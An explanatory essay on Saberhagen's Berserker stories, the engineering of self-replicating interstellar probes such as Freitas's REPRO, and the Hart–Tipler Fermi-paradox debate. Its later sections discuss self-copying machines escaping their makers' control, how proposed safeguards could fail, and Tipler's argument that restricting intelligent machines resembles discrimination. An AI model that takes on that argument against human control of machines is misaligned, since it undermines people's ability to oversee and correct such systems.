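# Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers and the debate over self-replicating probes

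## How did self-copying starships pass from fiction to engineering?

The Berserkers are self-directing war machines in a long series of stories by the American science-fiction writer Fred Saberhagen. They travel between the stars, build more of their kind and destroy every living thing they find. Scientists have discussed a milder idea, the self-replicating probe, since the 1970s. This uncrewed spacecraft would fly to another star, mine material there and build copies of itself, which would fly on to further stars. Nobody has built one. Both ideas come up in arguments about the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the lack of any sign of them. One working probe could in principle have descendants all over the Galaxy, so the debate also covers why we haven't found alien machines and what they might do to anyone they met.

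The stories are older than the engineering. Whether they had anything to do with it is much harder to establish.

### Saberhagen's machines

In the early summer of 1962, Saberhagen was plotting a story about a checkers-playing computer made from small boxes and coloured beads when he realised he had not invented the menace his hero would destroy. As he recalled in *The Berserker Story* (1977), he typed the first Berserker straight into a new opening paragraph. The magazine *If* published the story as "Fortress Ship" in January 1963.

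In the 1963 story later titled *Without a Thought*, Saberhagen's machine is a fortress nearly as wide as New Jersey, left over from a war between interstellar empires. Its makers, now long dead, gave it one basic command, to destroy all life, and meant it as a random factor to let loose in enemy territory. The humans who fight it believe that the decay of atoms in a block of some isotope determines its battle plan, so no opponent can predict it even in theory. It can turn the surface of a settled planet into dust and steam in two days. Later stories call the makers the Builders and say that the machines wiped them out soon after destroying their enemy.

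Nothing in this first story copies itself. That ability came later in the series, and by 1977 Saberhagen was describing secret automated bases where Berserkers repair and improve themselves and "add to their numbers by new construction". He used the bases to explain why the series could always continue. When he seemed to have destroyed the Berserkers in a 1965 story, his editor worried that the series was over, but they came back "as briskly as dandelions". A base that manufactures new machines is also closer to the later engineering than a ship that splits in two would be.

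Both parts of the idea, the killer spaceship and the self-copying machine, had appeared in earlier fiction. The SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* entry describes the spaceship in Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948) as a relic of a long-past interstellar war and a doomsday machine programmed to wipe out organic life. Saberhagen acknowledged the precedent in 1977 but said he had not known of any when he started. Machines that make more machines were also common in the magazines. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, lists a self-reproducing torpedo factory in A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), killer robots that manufacture and redesign themselves in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), and Dick's "Autofac" (1955), which ends with the seeds of self-reproducing factories heading into space.

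### Von Neumann's constructor and Arbib's probes

The scientific work starts with the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. But a machine that works from a description of itself seems to need a description that also describes the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann got out of this by using the description twice, as *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the same history, explains. His machine has a building unit A, a copying unit B and a control unit C. Write φ(X) for a tape that describes some machine X. Then

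A + φ(X) → X

B + φ(X) → φ(X)

and C makes the two steps happen in order. Now load the tape φ(A+B+C). The building unit follows it as instructions and produces a second A+B+C. The copying unit duplicates the same tape mark by mark, without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the duplicate. The tape never has to describe itself, so the regress does not arise. If the tape also describes some extra device D, every descendant carries D, and an accidental change in that stretch of tape passes to all later copies. Von Neumann wanted this to happen. He was after machines that could evolve into more complex ones.

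John von Neumann died in 1957, having worked out only one version of his self-copying machine in detail, on a grid of squares. The machine and its tape occupy roughly 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design leaves out fuel, energy and repair, and has nothing to do with spacecraft.

Michael Arbib, a computer scientist and neuroscientist who had worked on von Neumann's automata, made that connection in a 1974 paper on the likelihood of communicating intelligences on other planets. Most discussion of interstellar contact assumed radio, but Arbib suggested machines that would synthesise themselves from interstellar gas and reproduce each time they had travelled a set distance. Unlike a radio signal, which weakens as it spreads, the expanding sphere of machines would keep the same density. He then asked what would happen if the machines started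 to mutate.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, name Arbib as the first researcher to propose self-replicating probes in the scientific literature. The claim holds if it is limited to probes. *More Recent Developments*, the next chapter of the history, credits the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal with the first idea for a self-reproducing spacecraft of any kind. In 1929 he imagined hollow globes in space that could build further globes, but these were colonies of twenty or thirty thousand people each.

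Freitas and Merkle suggest that Arbib may have got the idea from fiction, and mention Saberhagen's 1967 *Berserker* book and van Vogt's *Voyage of the Space Beagle* as possible sources, but say that the answer is unknown. The dates allow it, but there is no other evidence. Freitas and Merkle are also wary of reading self-replication back into old stories. The physicist Michio Kaku had connected the monoliths of the 1968 film *2001* with such probes, but they found no self-copying in the novel or the short story behind it. The monoliths first copy themselves in Arthur C. Clarke's 1982 sequel.

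*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), in which Robert Freitas turned the idea into engineering, does not mention Berserkers. Freitas thanks the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell, who had proposed ordinary messenger probes, for the scepticism that prompted the work, and credits two popular books of the late 1970s, by Nigel Calder and Chris Boyce, with raising the subject of replicating spacecraft. He did use fiction in *Xenology* (Freitas 1979), a long survey of extraterrestrial life. His example of machine evolution there is Poul Anderson's story "Epilogue", in which self-copying robots evolve for three billion years on a sterilised Earth. Saberhagen does not appear in that discussion, so Freitas's documented debt to fiction is to Anderson, and it concerns evolution rather than extermination.

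The physicist Frank Tipler, who argued from 1980 onward that the absence of self-copying starships means we are alone, called them "von Neumann probes". Freitas and Merkle reject the label because computer scientists had used "von Neumann machine" since the 1940s for the ordinary stored-program computer, and because there is no evidence that von Neumann ever connected self-replication with interstellar travel. They consider "Arbib machines" but settle on "self-replicating probes". They also note that Tipler, whom people often credit with the idea, had left out the earlier work by oversight and acknowledged the omission thirteen years later. It was an easy mistake. Freitas's own 1980 reference list, at least in the draft now online, includes three works by Arbib on automata but not the 1974 paper. Tipler's name for the probes is still in use. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes*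 (2026) and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) both use it, while citing Freitas for the concept.

### REPRO, step by step

Freitas started from an existing design. The British Interplanetary Society had published Project Daedalus in 1978, a study of an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, at 12 per cent of the speed of light. As Freitas summarised it in *Xenology*, Daedalus weighs 54,000 tonnes, of which 50,000 are fuel, and takes 50 years to get there. It does not stop. A probe that is to reproduce must stop, and this multiplies everything. Freitas doubled the payload to 1,000 tonnes, doubled Daedalus to brake it, and then needed a booster stage about a hundred times heavier than the braking vehicle to get the whole thing moving. The probe, which he called REPRO, weighs 10.7 million tonnes at launch. Only 560,000 tonnes of that is not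 fuel. (The 2004 summary by Freitas and Merkle gives a dry mass of 107,000 tonnes, but in the 1980 paper this is the mass of the braking vehicle with its fuel.)

When REPRO arrives, it enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet, perhaps 100 kilometres across and with the composition of an average asteroid. It lowers a 443-tonne seed to the surface, along with a 412-megawatt power plant from the ship and a few ageing repair robots. The seed contains nine kinds of machine, including miners, refineries, haulers, computers, and robots that fabricate and assemble parts. These machines spend 500 years building a factory, which then takes another 500 years to build one new REPRO with its own seed.

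The two halves of that schedule follow different arithmetic. The factory consists of the same modular parts as the seed, so for the first 500 years the seed is in effect making more seed, and its mass grows exponentially:

M(t) = M₀ · e^(Xt), with X = 6.66 per 500 years.

On these figures, the factory grows from 443 to 346,000 tonnes, a 781-fold increase, or 9.6 doublings of about 52 years each. Freitas and Merkle later quoted a doubling time of 53.7 years, which fits growth to 283,000 tonnes (639-fold, or 9.3 doublings). This smaller mass is the 1980 paper's subtotal for the machines, before Freitas adds a reserve of 18 per cent. Either way, the factory grows by little more than one per cent a year, which Freitas considered modest for automated industry. It then builds the probe at a constant rate.

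Without the factory, the seed would have to do the same job with 1/781 of the machinery, and the first copy would take 390,000 years.

Freitas calculated that if the factory kept growing for 1,000 years, it could build three probes every two years. After 1,500 years of growth, it could use up the entire moon, which holds enough material for about 40,000 probes, in 33 years. He presented this as an interesting extension of the mission. Only the instruction about when to stop growing separates a factory that builds one probe every five centuries from one that consumes the moon.

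REPRO needs 10.1 million tonnes of helium-3 and deuterium as fuel. Processing plants hanging from hot-air balloons in the giant planet's atmosphere separate out the two isotopes, and 100 tankers carry them up to the moon. About 21 balloons must be working at any time, and each lasts some 19 years, so the factory must build 560 of them to fill one probe's tanks.

Whether the moon can supply the rest is a question of closure, the degree to which a replicator can provide every material, part and instruction that its copy needs. Freitas went through the Daedalus parts, scaled them up, and listed the elements in each part whose material the Daedalus engineers had specified. That left about 55 per cent of the non-fuel mass unaccounted for. To estimate its composition, he averaged US consumption of materials over 1972 to 1976, excluded items such as the carbon black in car tyres, favoured elements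 that the aerospace and electronics industries use, and applied the resulting proportions. The resulting inventory had more than 80 elements. He then divided the required amount of each element by its abundance in asteroidal rock to find how much ore the factory would have to process.

Freitas's factory would have to mine 3,860 kilograms of rock a second for 500 years, about 60 billion tonnes in total, leaving a pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. Two thirds of that rock would be mined for its molybdenum, because the probe needs nearly 64,000 tonnes of the metal and the rock contains less than two parts per million. Freitas considered making the scarce elements by nuclear transmutation, but dropped the idea when he calculated that the power supply would have nearly seven times the mass of the factory.

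On paper, then, closure in materials holds, but it requires a lot of digging. The estimate is crude. Freitas assumed that a robot factory would use elements in the proportions of 1970s America, though there is no particular reason it should, and that its refineries would be ten times as productive for their mass as a contemporary design for a lunar aluminium plant. He claimed only plausibility, and remarked that a probe designed around common elements might be ten times lighter or quicker to copy.

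Electronics were a bigger problem than ore. At the speed of 1970s chip-making, the seed would have needed 709 tonnes of electronics fabricators alone, well over its entire mass. Freitas proposed having some of the robots build only more of their own kind for the first 267 years, then converting them to electronics work.

The instructions also have to survive for a thousand years. The seed carries six read-only memory stores, each with a full description of the probe, the seed and the factory, about nine trillion bits. Three stay near the factory, and haulers bury the other three on the far side of the moon in case a disaster destroys the site. To get instructions, the computers read two of the nearby stores in parallel and use the third to break the tie if they disagree. Before a new probe leaves, the factory fills six blank stores with data polled from at least three of the originals. As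 in von Neumann's scheme, each store has instructions for copying a store onto a blank one, rather than a description of its own contents.

Some errors would still get through, which raises Arbib's question again. Freitas used the mutation rate of living genes as a guide and estimated that significant evolution would take a million generations, or a billion years. Exploring the whole Galaxy should take about ten million years, so the first waves of probes would hardly change. But he also considered probes that meet and combine their memory stores, a form of sexual reproduction. These might evolve in one to ten million years, and he saw a remote possibility of a machine ecology with predators and prey. The billion-year estimate therefore depends on designing probes not to combine their memories, and on applying a biological mutation rate to a memory system built to have far fewer errors.

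### When copying pays

Even a REPRO that worked might be a poor way to explore. Freitas guessed that it would cost about 100 times as much as a Daedalus, and its first offspring would send nothing back for more than a thousand years. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) worked out when self-replication would become the better strategy. In one model, the home civilization builds a simple probe every ten years and sends each to its own group of stars. In the other, it launches a single self-replicating probe whose descendants divide the stars among themselves. All craft travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and the two strategies are compared by the number of star systems from which complete reports have arrived home.

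For fewer than about 1,000 stars, within roughly 100 light-years, simple probes that each visit one star return information faster than self-replicating ones. Probes that tour many stars remain competitive at larger scales. Beyond a million stars, or about 1,000 light-years, replication beats every alternative, provided that the programme runs for more than 10,000 years. Changing the speed of the ships or the density of stars barely affects these thresholds, and even cutting the reproduction time tenfold does not change the ranking. Cost matters more. If a self-replicating probe costs only 100 times as much as a simple one, it is the cheaper choice from about 100 stars upward.

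Valdes and Freitas concluded that an alien probe found in the Solar System probably came from within 1,000 light-years if it cannot copy itself, and from much farther away if it can. Their model favors replication by assuming that every daughter probe arrives and works. A lineage that lost most of its probes on each hop would do worse and might die out.

### How near is the engineering?

REPRO assumed fusion rockets and centuries of unattended industry. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) complained that Freitas had supplied no concrete system architecture. The complaint is slightly unfair, since Freitas gave masses for thirteen kinds of robot, but he took those masses from industrial averages rather than designs. Borgue and Hein instead asked how much of a probe under 100 kilograms could copy itself with current or near-term technology, mostly 3D printing. They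 concluded that small self-replicating probes are feasible if they bring their microchips and other complex electronics with them.

That exception is large because the available printers for solar cells and electronics, the hardest parts to make, weighed more than 100 kilograms, which was more than the whole probe. A probe that carries its chips can also make only as many copies as it has chips for, a limit that REPRO did not have. The physical self-replicators that existed in 2020 assembled copies of themselves from prefabricated parts. Borgue and Hein also thought AI was too immature to run mining and manufacturing without human help, though that part of their assessment has become outdated fastest.

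Others have worked on the missing parts. *Self replicating probes in SETI* reports that electric motors have already been 3D-printed and could in future be made from extraterrestrial material. It also describes a method, still only proposed, for printing neural-network circuits from similar ingredients. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes 20-tonne factory modules that rely on common rock-forming minerals, which is roughly the redesign Freitas had recommended after his molybdenum problem. According to this plan, lunar rock with some asteroid material would give full closure in materials. Each module would draw two megawatts from a fission reactor, about seven times as much power per tonne as Freitas allowed his factory.

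*More Recent Developments* describes an intermediate approach that Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed in 2013, in which lunar industry would start with partial replication, controlled remotely from Earth, and work toward self-sufficiency. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) goes further by dropping complete self-copying, which it calls "a strong and dangerous requirement". Its machines repair themselves, scavenge, carry modular spares and copy what they can. Only well-established sites launch new probes, and they do so at irregular intervals.

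## Does the absence of such probes show that we are alone?

The Galaxy is so old that if another civilization had ever launched a self-replicating probe, copies of it should have reached the Solar System by now. Nobody has found any, which some take as evidence that we are alone. The first published version of this argument was about living colonists rather than machines.

Michael Hart, an American astrophysicist, began *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart 1975) with what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He rejected four explanations for it: that interstellar travel is impossible, that aliens chose not to come, that they have not had time, and that they came and left. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and stop again, with about nine times its own weight in fuel.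 Colonists who kept moving at that speed would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with stops. Lack of time could explain a civilization's absence only if it had set out in the last two million years, about 1/5,000 of the Galaxy's history.

Hart argued that a reason for staying at home can explain Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, only if it applies to every civilization at every time. Even if the inhabitants of Vega preferred contemplation to travel in 600,000 BC, they might have changed their minds a thousand years later, and their preferences wouldn't explain why nobody came from Procyon or Altair. Much of the later dispute is about whether this requirement is fair.

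*The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) points out that Hart wrote only one sentence about robots. David Viewing published a similar argument the same year as Hart but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that other civilizations might exist and that we should look for their probes.

### Tipler's version

Frank Tipler put self-copying machines in place of the colonists. His paper came out in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1980 and in Catalan a year later, as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler 1981). He also wrote a short version for the magazine *Physics Today*, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler 1981). The argument has four premises:

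1. A species that can communicate between the stars has rockets at least as good as ours and will, within about a century, build a self-replicating machine with human-level intelligence.
2. One successful launch is enough, because the copies carry on by themselves even if their makers die out.
3. The copies reach every star in the Galaxy in less than 300 million years.
4. No such probe is in the Solar System.

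Tipler concluded that we are the only intelligent species in the Galaxy. The premises about copying and speed have a wide margin for error because the Galaxy is so old. The conclusion depends mostly on what a communicating species will do, and the list omits that a species able to build such a machine must also decide to launch it.

Tipler argued that any reason to send radio signals is a better reason to send a probe. With a probe, the sender doesn't have to guess which frequency the aliens are listening to. If all else failed, the machine could build a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles long and put it in orbit around their planet. A probe would also return information about other stars even if there was nobody to talk to. And because all living things on Earth spread into new environments when they can, Tipler expected at least some members of any intelligent species to try.

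*Physics Today* printed about a dozen letters responding to Tipler's article in March 1982. Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, welcomed it as a challenge to an assumption that scientists had hardly questioned. Most other correspondents thought he was wrong. Tipler (1982) replied in the same issue and described his article as a summary of three longer papers.

### How long would it take?

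The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. A probe travelling at 100 kilometres a second, or 1/3,000 of the speed of light, would cross it in 300 million years. At 30 kilometres a second, or 1/10,000 of the speed of light, the crossing would take a billion years.

The radio astronomer Frank Drake took Tipler's speed to be 100 kilometres a second, and Tipler replied that he had explicitly assumed 30. Drake was closer, since Tipler's 1980 paper used 3 × 10⁻⁴ of the speed of light, about 90 kilometres a second. Tipler thought a chemical rocket could reach that speed by swinging past Jupiter, falling toward the Sun and firing its engine at the closest point. The figure of 300 million years depends on that speed. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler 2007) contains a similar slip. In it, a probe takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star and its descendants fill the Galaxy in 100 million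 years, but at the first probe's speed they would need nearly a billion.

The error matters little, because a billion years is still less than a tenth of the Galaxy's age. The first probe can also build faster ones when it arrives. Tipler considered descendants that travel at a twentieth of the speed of light and take 100 years to copy themselves. With stars five light-years apart, they would advance five light-years every 200 years and cross the Galaxy in four million years.

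The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that expansion would be much slower. In their 1981 model, settlers spread by diffusion, as an animal population spreads across a continent. Each colony has to grow first, and people leave mainly when their own world fills up, so settlement advances more slowly than the ships travel. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite this work for an estimate that exploring the Galaxy's disc would take 50 million to a billion years. If stars are five light-years apart, a crossing takes about 20,000 hops, so each hop takes between 2,500 and 50,000 years. At a tenth of the speed of light, the flight takes only 50 of those years, and the rest pass before the next ships leave.

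But even a billion years is short enough for Tipler's argument. Slow expansion can explain an empty Solar System only if the settlers also stop or die out. In a later essay, Sagan and Newman disputed the assumption that colonies would expand without limit and last for millions of years. Other models leave large unsettled gaps because some colonies never send out ships of their own. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, replies that these objections apply to colonists rather than probes. A probe needs raw material, but it doesn't need a planet that is pleasant to live on, and it leaves when its copies are ready. Even REPRO, with its thousand years of construction, would wait less than half as long at each stop as the fastest settlers in that range.

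### Would anyone build one and send it?

Drake complained that Tipler treated what is possible as inevitable. He estimated that a self-replicating probe would weigh at least hundreds of tonnes, because it would have to carry mining and manufacturing equipment that can cope with unfamiliar terrain. A slow one would cost more than the Apollo programme and produce nothing for 100,000 years. To get results in about a century, it would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, with a kinetic energy of about 10²¹ joules. Allowing for losses, Drake put the requirement at 10²² joules, about as much energy as the United States produced in a century. He thought a civilization with that much energy would rather improve its own planet, settle its own system and listen for radio signals.

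Tipler first defended the slow probe, which would make the billion-year crossing at 30 kilometres a second. He calculated that a 1,000-tonne probe would need a launch mass 100,000 times its own to leave the Earth's surface, reach that speed and brake at its destination. From the outer Solar System, 10,000 times would be enough. If the fuel cost as much as petrol, the Earth launch would cost $30 billion and the outer Solar System launch $3 billion. For the faster flight, Tipler allowed a mass ratio of up to a million in the 1980 paper, which would raise the cost of the same probe to as much as $300 billion.

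Tipler said that the energy for the fast probe would come from thermonuclear explosions behind the ship, not from power stations on Earth, as Drake had assumed. He accepted that the fuel would cost about $100 trillion at current prices. But the price of raw materials had been falling relative to wages for two centuries, and if this continued for another 400 years, the cost would drop to $100 billion. A society with ten to a hundred times as many people would find this as easy to raise as $1–10 billion was in 1982. The extrapolation is bold, particularly for helium-3 from a giant planet. It also shows only that a rich civilization could afford a probe, while Drake had doubted that it would want one.

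Michael Gerver, who worked on nuclear fusion, put a number on the same point. Humans find it hard to spend $30 billion on research that will pay off in 10 or 20 years. He could easily believe that the chance of any given species spending that much for a return 10,000 years away was less than one in ten billion. If so, every habitable planet in the Galaxy might have an intelligent species. The number is a guess, but so is Tipler's assumption that the chance is close to one. Hart's demand for universality has less force here than it seems to, because Gerver only needs exceptions to be very rare.

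Jonathan Katz, at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that such a machine could be built. He wrote that self-reproducing machines can exist, since life is an example, but that nobody knew how to make a simpler one. He thought experts could safely forecast success within a century because they would not live to be proved wrong. He added that no machine was at all intelligent or any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. His remark about intelligence is now badly out of date, but nobody has yet built a machine that digs up rock and turns it into a copy of itself.

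Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks that progress toward a self-replicating probe strengthens Tipler's case. Sagan had used the Copernican principle, the idea that humans are not special, to argue that other intelligent species must exist. Ellery uses the same principle to support Tipler. He argues that humans are now developing self-replication, through 3D-printed motors and plans for industry on the Moon, so any other technological species would probably do the same. He sees many reasons to send probes, from scouting for future settlers to insurance against disaster, and sees indifference to new knowledge as the only reason not to.

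This is a reasonable answer to Katz, although it relies on a technology that humans haven't finished and on a sample of one species. It doesn't answer Gerver, because the fact that we're developing self-replicating machines for lunar industry is weak evidence that we'll pay to send one to another star.

Ellery expects little evolution among the probes because he calculates that 24 generations would produce roughly enough of them for every star, but this calculation ignores distance. If every probe makes two copies and continues to work, the population triples in each generation and reaches about 280 billion after 24. (Ellery gives 424 billion, but he adds up the populations of all 24 generations, which counts probes that are still working more than once.) A lineage that crosses the Galaxy in steps of five light-years goes through about 20,000 generations. To cross it in 24, the average step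 would have to be more than 4,000 light-years.

### Is nothing here?

Freitas, the designer of REPRO, objected in 1983 that nobody had searched the Solar System well enough to call it empty. The sphere that encloses Pluto's orbit has a volume of about 260,000 cubic astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). He calculated that telescopes could have spotted a shiny ten-metre probe in only the nearest four cubic units. Spacecraft had photographed about 0.05 per cent of the solid surface beyond Earth sharply enough to show one. Even a factory might have escaped notice, since ten finished probes together have only the mass of an asteroid 400 metres wide. This comparison understates how much a factory would disturb its surroundings, because by his own earlier estimate it would dig through some 600 times that mass of rock to build a single probe. Still,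 in 1983 a pit on a small moon of a giant planet would have been very easy to miss. His follow-up, *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), calls Tipler's argument a "sophism".

Tipler had admitted in 1980 that the evidence was not completely conclusive, since advanced beings could hide. But he thought that they would probably have arrived when there was only single-celled life on Earth and no reason to hide, and that the asteroid belt would be full of their debris by now. Freitas's objection applies even if nobody is hiding, because a probe could be in plain view and we might not have looked.

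Some of the gaps have since closed. Ellery notes that the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon at half-metre resolution without revealing an artefact, and that telescope searches of the stable points in the Earth–Moon system have found nothing either. But he agrees with Freitas that the Solar System as a whole is not mapped well enough to rule out probes. Cameras would need a resolution of ten centimetres to find human-sized objects on the roughly 10,000 candidate carbon-rich asteroids.

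His later paper, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, weakens the premise further by concluding that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes, which undercuts Tipler's point about debris. Ellery suggests looking on the Moon instead, for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium that a nuclear reactor built from lunar material would have left behind. He also makes the much more speculative proposal that a visiting probe might have buried a gift there, perhaps a universal constructor, in exchange for what it took.

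Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) say in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* that the search for alien artefacts has attracted relatively little formal scientific interest. Their methods include checking photographs taken before Sputnik, when no human satellites could cause flashes, and looking for the reddened spectrum of metal that has spent a long time in space. They also demonstrate a search inside the Earth's shadow, where sunlight cannot glint off satellites and debris. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes sifting a cubic metre of lunar soil for tiny fragments of alien technology, because grains of that size can survive the journey between stars. Such debris could come from a civilization that never sent a working probe here.

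No search has found a confirmed artefact, but Vidal and colleagues consider the Hart–Tipler argument flawed because we have barely looked. The record on Earth is especially poor, since erosion and the movement of the crust would probably have erased the remains of any civilization more than about four million years old. The evidence against a large, active population of machines is much stronger than the evidence against one quiet probe, or a visit that ended a hundred million years ago.

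### Who would the argument rule out?

Tipler used the absence of probes, if it is real, to set a statistical limit. About 10¹¹ star systems in the Galaxy are old enough to have produced a communicating species whose probes would have reached us, and none did. The probability p that a given system produces one is therefore at most about 10⁻¹¹, and the expected number in the Galaxy is at most one, namely us.

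John Willburn, of the US Army Electronic Proving Ground, objected in *Physics Today* that this is an upper bound rather than a measurement. He also called the reasoning circular because it assumes that no other system has produced a civilization. Tipler replied that a civilization of the kind he described would already have contacted us, so we have in effect sampled all those systems and found nothing. His reply removes the circularity only if we already accept that such civilizations launch probes and that no probes are here. Willburn was right that the result is a bound, but the 1980 paper already states it as one.

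The bound also applies to less than Tipler claimed. Let q be the fraction of civilizations that launch a successful lineage of probes. An empty Solar System then limits the product of the two probabilities:

p × q ≲ 10⁻¹¹

If every civilization launches probes, there should be about one civilization. If only one in a thousand does, about a thousand civilizations could have arisen without any probe reaching us. At Gerver's figure of one in ten billion, the absence of probes sets practically no limit on the number of civilizations.

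Tipler considered civilizations that never launch probes. If a new one appears every ten years, Sagan's optimistic rate, and all of them lose interest or destroy themselves within a century of developing interstellar radio, then about ten exist at any time. They would usually be too far apart and too short-lived to talk to each other. This is a good argument against expecting a radio signal from such civilizations, but it doesn't show that we are alone. It also leaves out civilizations that last for a million years and stay at home, which Tipler found implausible. Hart was more careful and allowed that our descendants might meet a few civilizations that had never taken up interstellar travel.

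David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, makes the restriction explicit in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. He extends the argument from one galaxy to the whole Universe, and replaces probes with "infections", meaning anything artificial that spreads and stops the places it reaches from producing observers like us. Infections start at random, at a rate λ per galaxy, and spread outward at a fixed speed while the expansion of space carries galaxies apart. The infected fraction of the Universe today is

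f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed and on how early the first infections could start. Most of k comes from the volume that the waves cover, so it grows roughly with the cube of their speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the Universe is infected if only one galaxy in a million has ever launched an infection. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Ten times as many launches take the infected fraction from half to 99.9 per cent.

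These limits are extremely tight, but they apply only to launches of things that suppress observers. They are compatible with a million civilizations per galaxy, if practically none launch such things, and with a quiet probe in the asteroid belt.

Kipping himself notes that observers can exist only in the uninfected part of the Universe, however small it is, so our existence alone is weak evidence that the infected fraction is small. The model also doesn't assume that an infected region looks any different, so it gives astronomers nothing specific to look for. The Self-Indication Assumption, a disputed rule of reasoning, gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. If civilizations and infections become common together, the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when about 63 per cent of the Universe is infected. Under that assumption, infections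 probably do occur and we live in a region that they haven't reached.

Kipping told Universe Today that he had no good answer. If civilizations are common, fewer than one star system in ten quadrillion can ever have launched self-replicating probes, and he found it hard to imagine a future obstacle that would stop civilizations so reliably. Civilizations may instead be rare, but life appeared early on Earth, so it is unclear which step toward intelligence is so difficult.

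## Could machines like the Berserkers explain the silence?

Tipler's argument depends on probes continuing to do what their makers intended. Several critics replied that self-copying machines would be dangerous, but they drew three different conclusions. Careful civilizations might never release such probes, the probes might prey on each other until few remained, or they might prey on civilizations, which is the Berserker hypothesis. People confuse these answers because they all involve loss of control. But caution explains the silence only if every civilization is careful, whereas the Berserker hypothesis requires only one careless or hostile civilization.

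### Too dangerous to launch?

Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, and a science-fiction novelist, argued for caution in *Physics Today* in March 1982. He wrote that no template guarantees perfect copies and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines in flight. The altered machines might compete with their makers for raw materials in other solar systems. One might return deranged and try to destroy its makers' biosphere. Benford added that science fiction had been exploring several of these ideas for decades, though he named no author.

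He allowed that some societies might build replicators, but he thought a society that could plan a thousand-year research programme would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). He thought the Galaxy might contain thousands of such zones without much overlap. But about 2,600 zones with a radius of 300 parsecs would have the same total area as the Galaxy's disc, so if there were thousands, the Solar System would have a good chance of lying inside one. The range limit is also an instruction that every copy inherits, and a cosmic ray can damage it like any other instruction.

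Carl Sagan and William Newman went further in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983), their reply to Tipler. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they thought no one would build self-reproducing probes because, like viruses, the probes would endanger their creators and every species they met. Unchecked copying would be fast. A factory like REPRO's, which doubles in about 52 years, would match the mass of the asteroid belt in less than 3,000 years if it never stopped growing and could use all the rock.

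But a ban has to hold everywhere. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations are not unified in purpose, and that once the technology is good enough, a few individuals could build a fleet illegally. Barrow and Tipler (1986), in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, expected the price of a $30 billion probe to fall in 800 years to the equivalent of $4,000 when they wrote. Tens of millions of people could then buy one. This makes Gerver's tiny odds harder to defend, since he was thinking of a species that has to agree on a huge expense. If probes stay expensive, a ban is much more plausible.

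Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, list groups that might want to leave regardless of what the majority thought, including space enthusiasts, some religious groups, criminals and the oppressed. They add that a government that wanted to stop anyone from escaping would do best to send its own police probes ahead of them. Enforcing a ban on self-replicating probes in this way might fill the Galaxy with such probes.

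Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow suggested two ways to avoid losing control of the probes. The makers could build the controlling program so deeply into each probe that a copy without it could not reproduce. They could also have the probes set up colonies of the makers' own species, and keep the probes less intelligent than the colonists, who could destroy any that went astray. The first safeguard would fail if an error changed what the program did but left the probe able to copy itself. Relying on colonists would give up much of the appeal of Tipler's original scheme, in which a machine with human-level intelligence needed nobody to look after it.

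Barrow and Tipler thought the makers most likely wouldn't mind. They considered an intelligent machine to be a person, and an heir that could continue a civilization after its biological founders died out. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1986, Tipler used the same reasoning against Sagan and compared restrictions on the reproduction of such machines to racial discrimination. This moral argument against control doesn't show that uncontrolled probes would be safe, and a society could accept it and still decide not to create the machines.

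Even a perfect ban on self-replicating probes wouldn't explain the absence of living colonists. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, of the Los Alamos laboratory, asked in the same issue of *Physics Today* how anyone could guarantee that the machines wouldn't turn on us. They still agreed with Tipler that humans may be the Galaxy's first technological species, because they expected people to make the journey themselves and fill the Galaxy within 100 million years.

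### Probes that eat probes

Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, three Californian readers of *Physics Today*, accepted that civilizations might launch replicators but doubted that the machines would keep cooperating. They wrote in 1982 that some probes would sooner or later treat other probes as a richer and more accessible source of raw material than rock. A mechanism for recognising sibling probes would prevent this at first. But they argued from the second law of thermodynamics that a perfectly reliable mechanism would require infinite energy, so the probes' mechanism must eventually fail.

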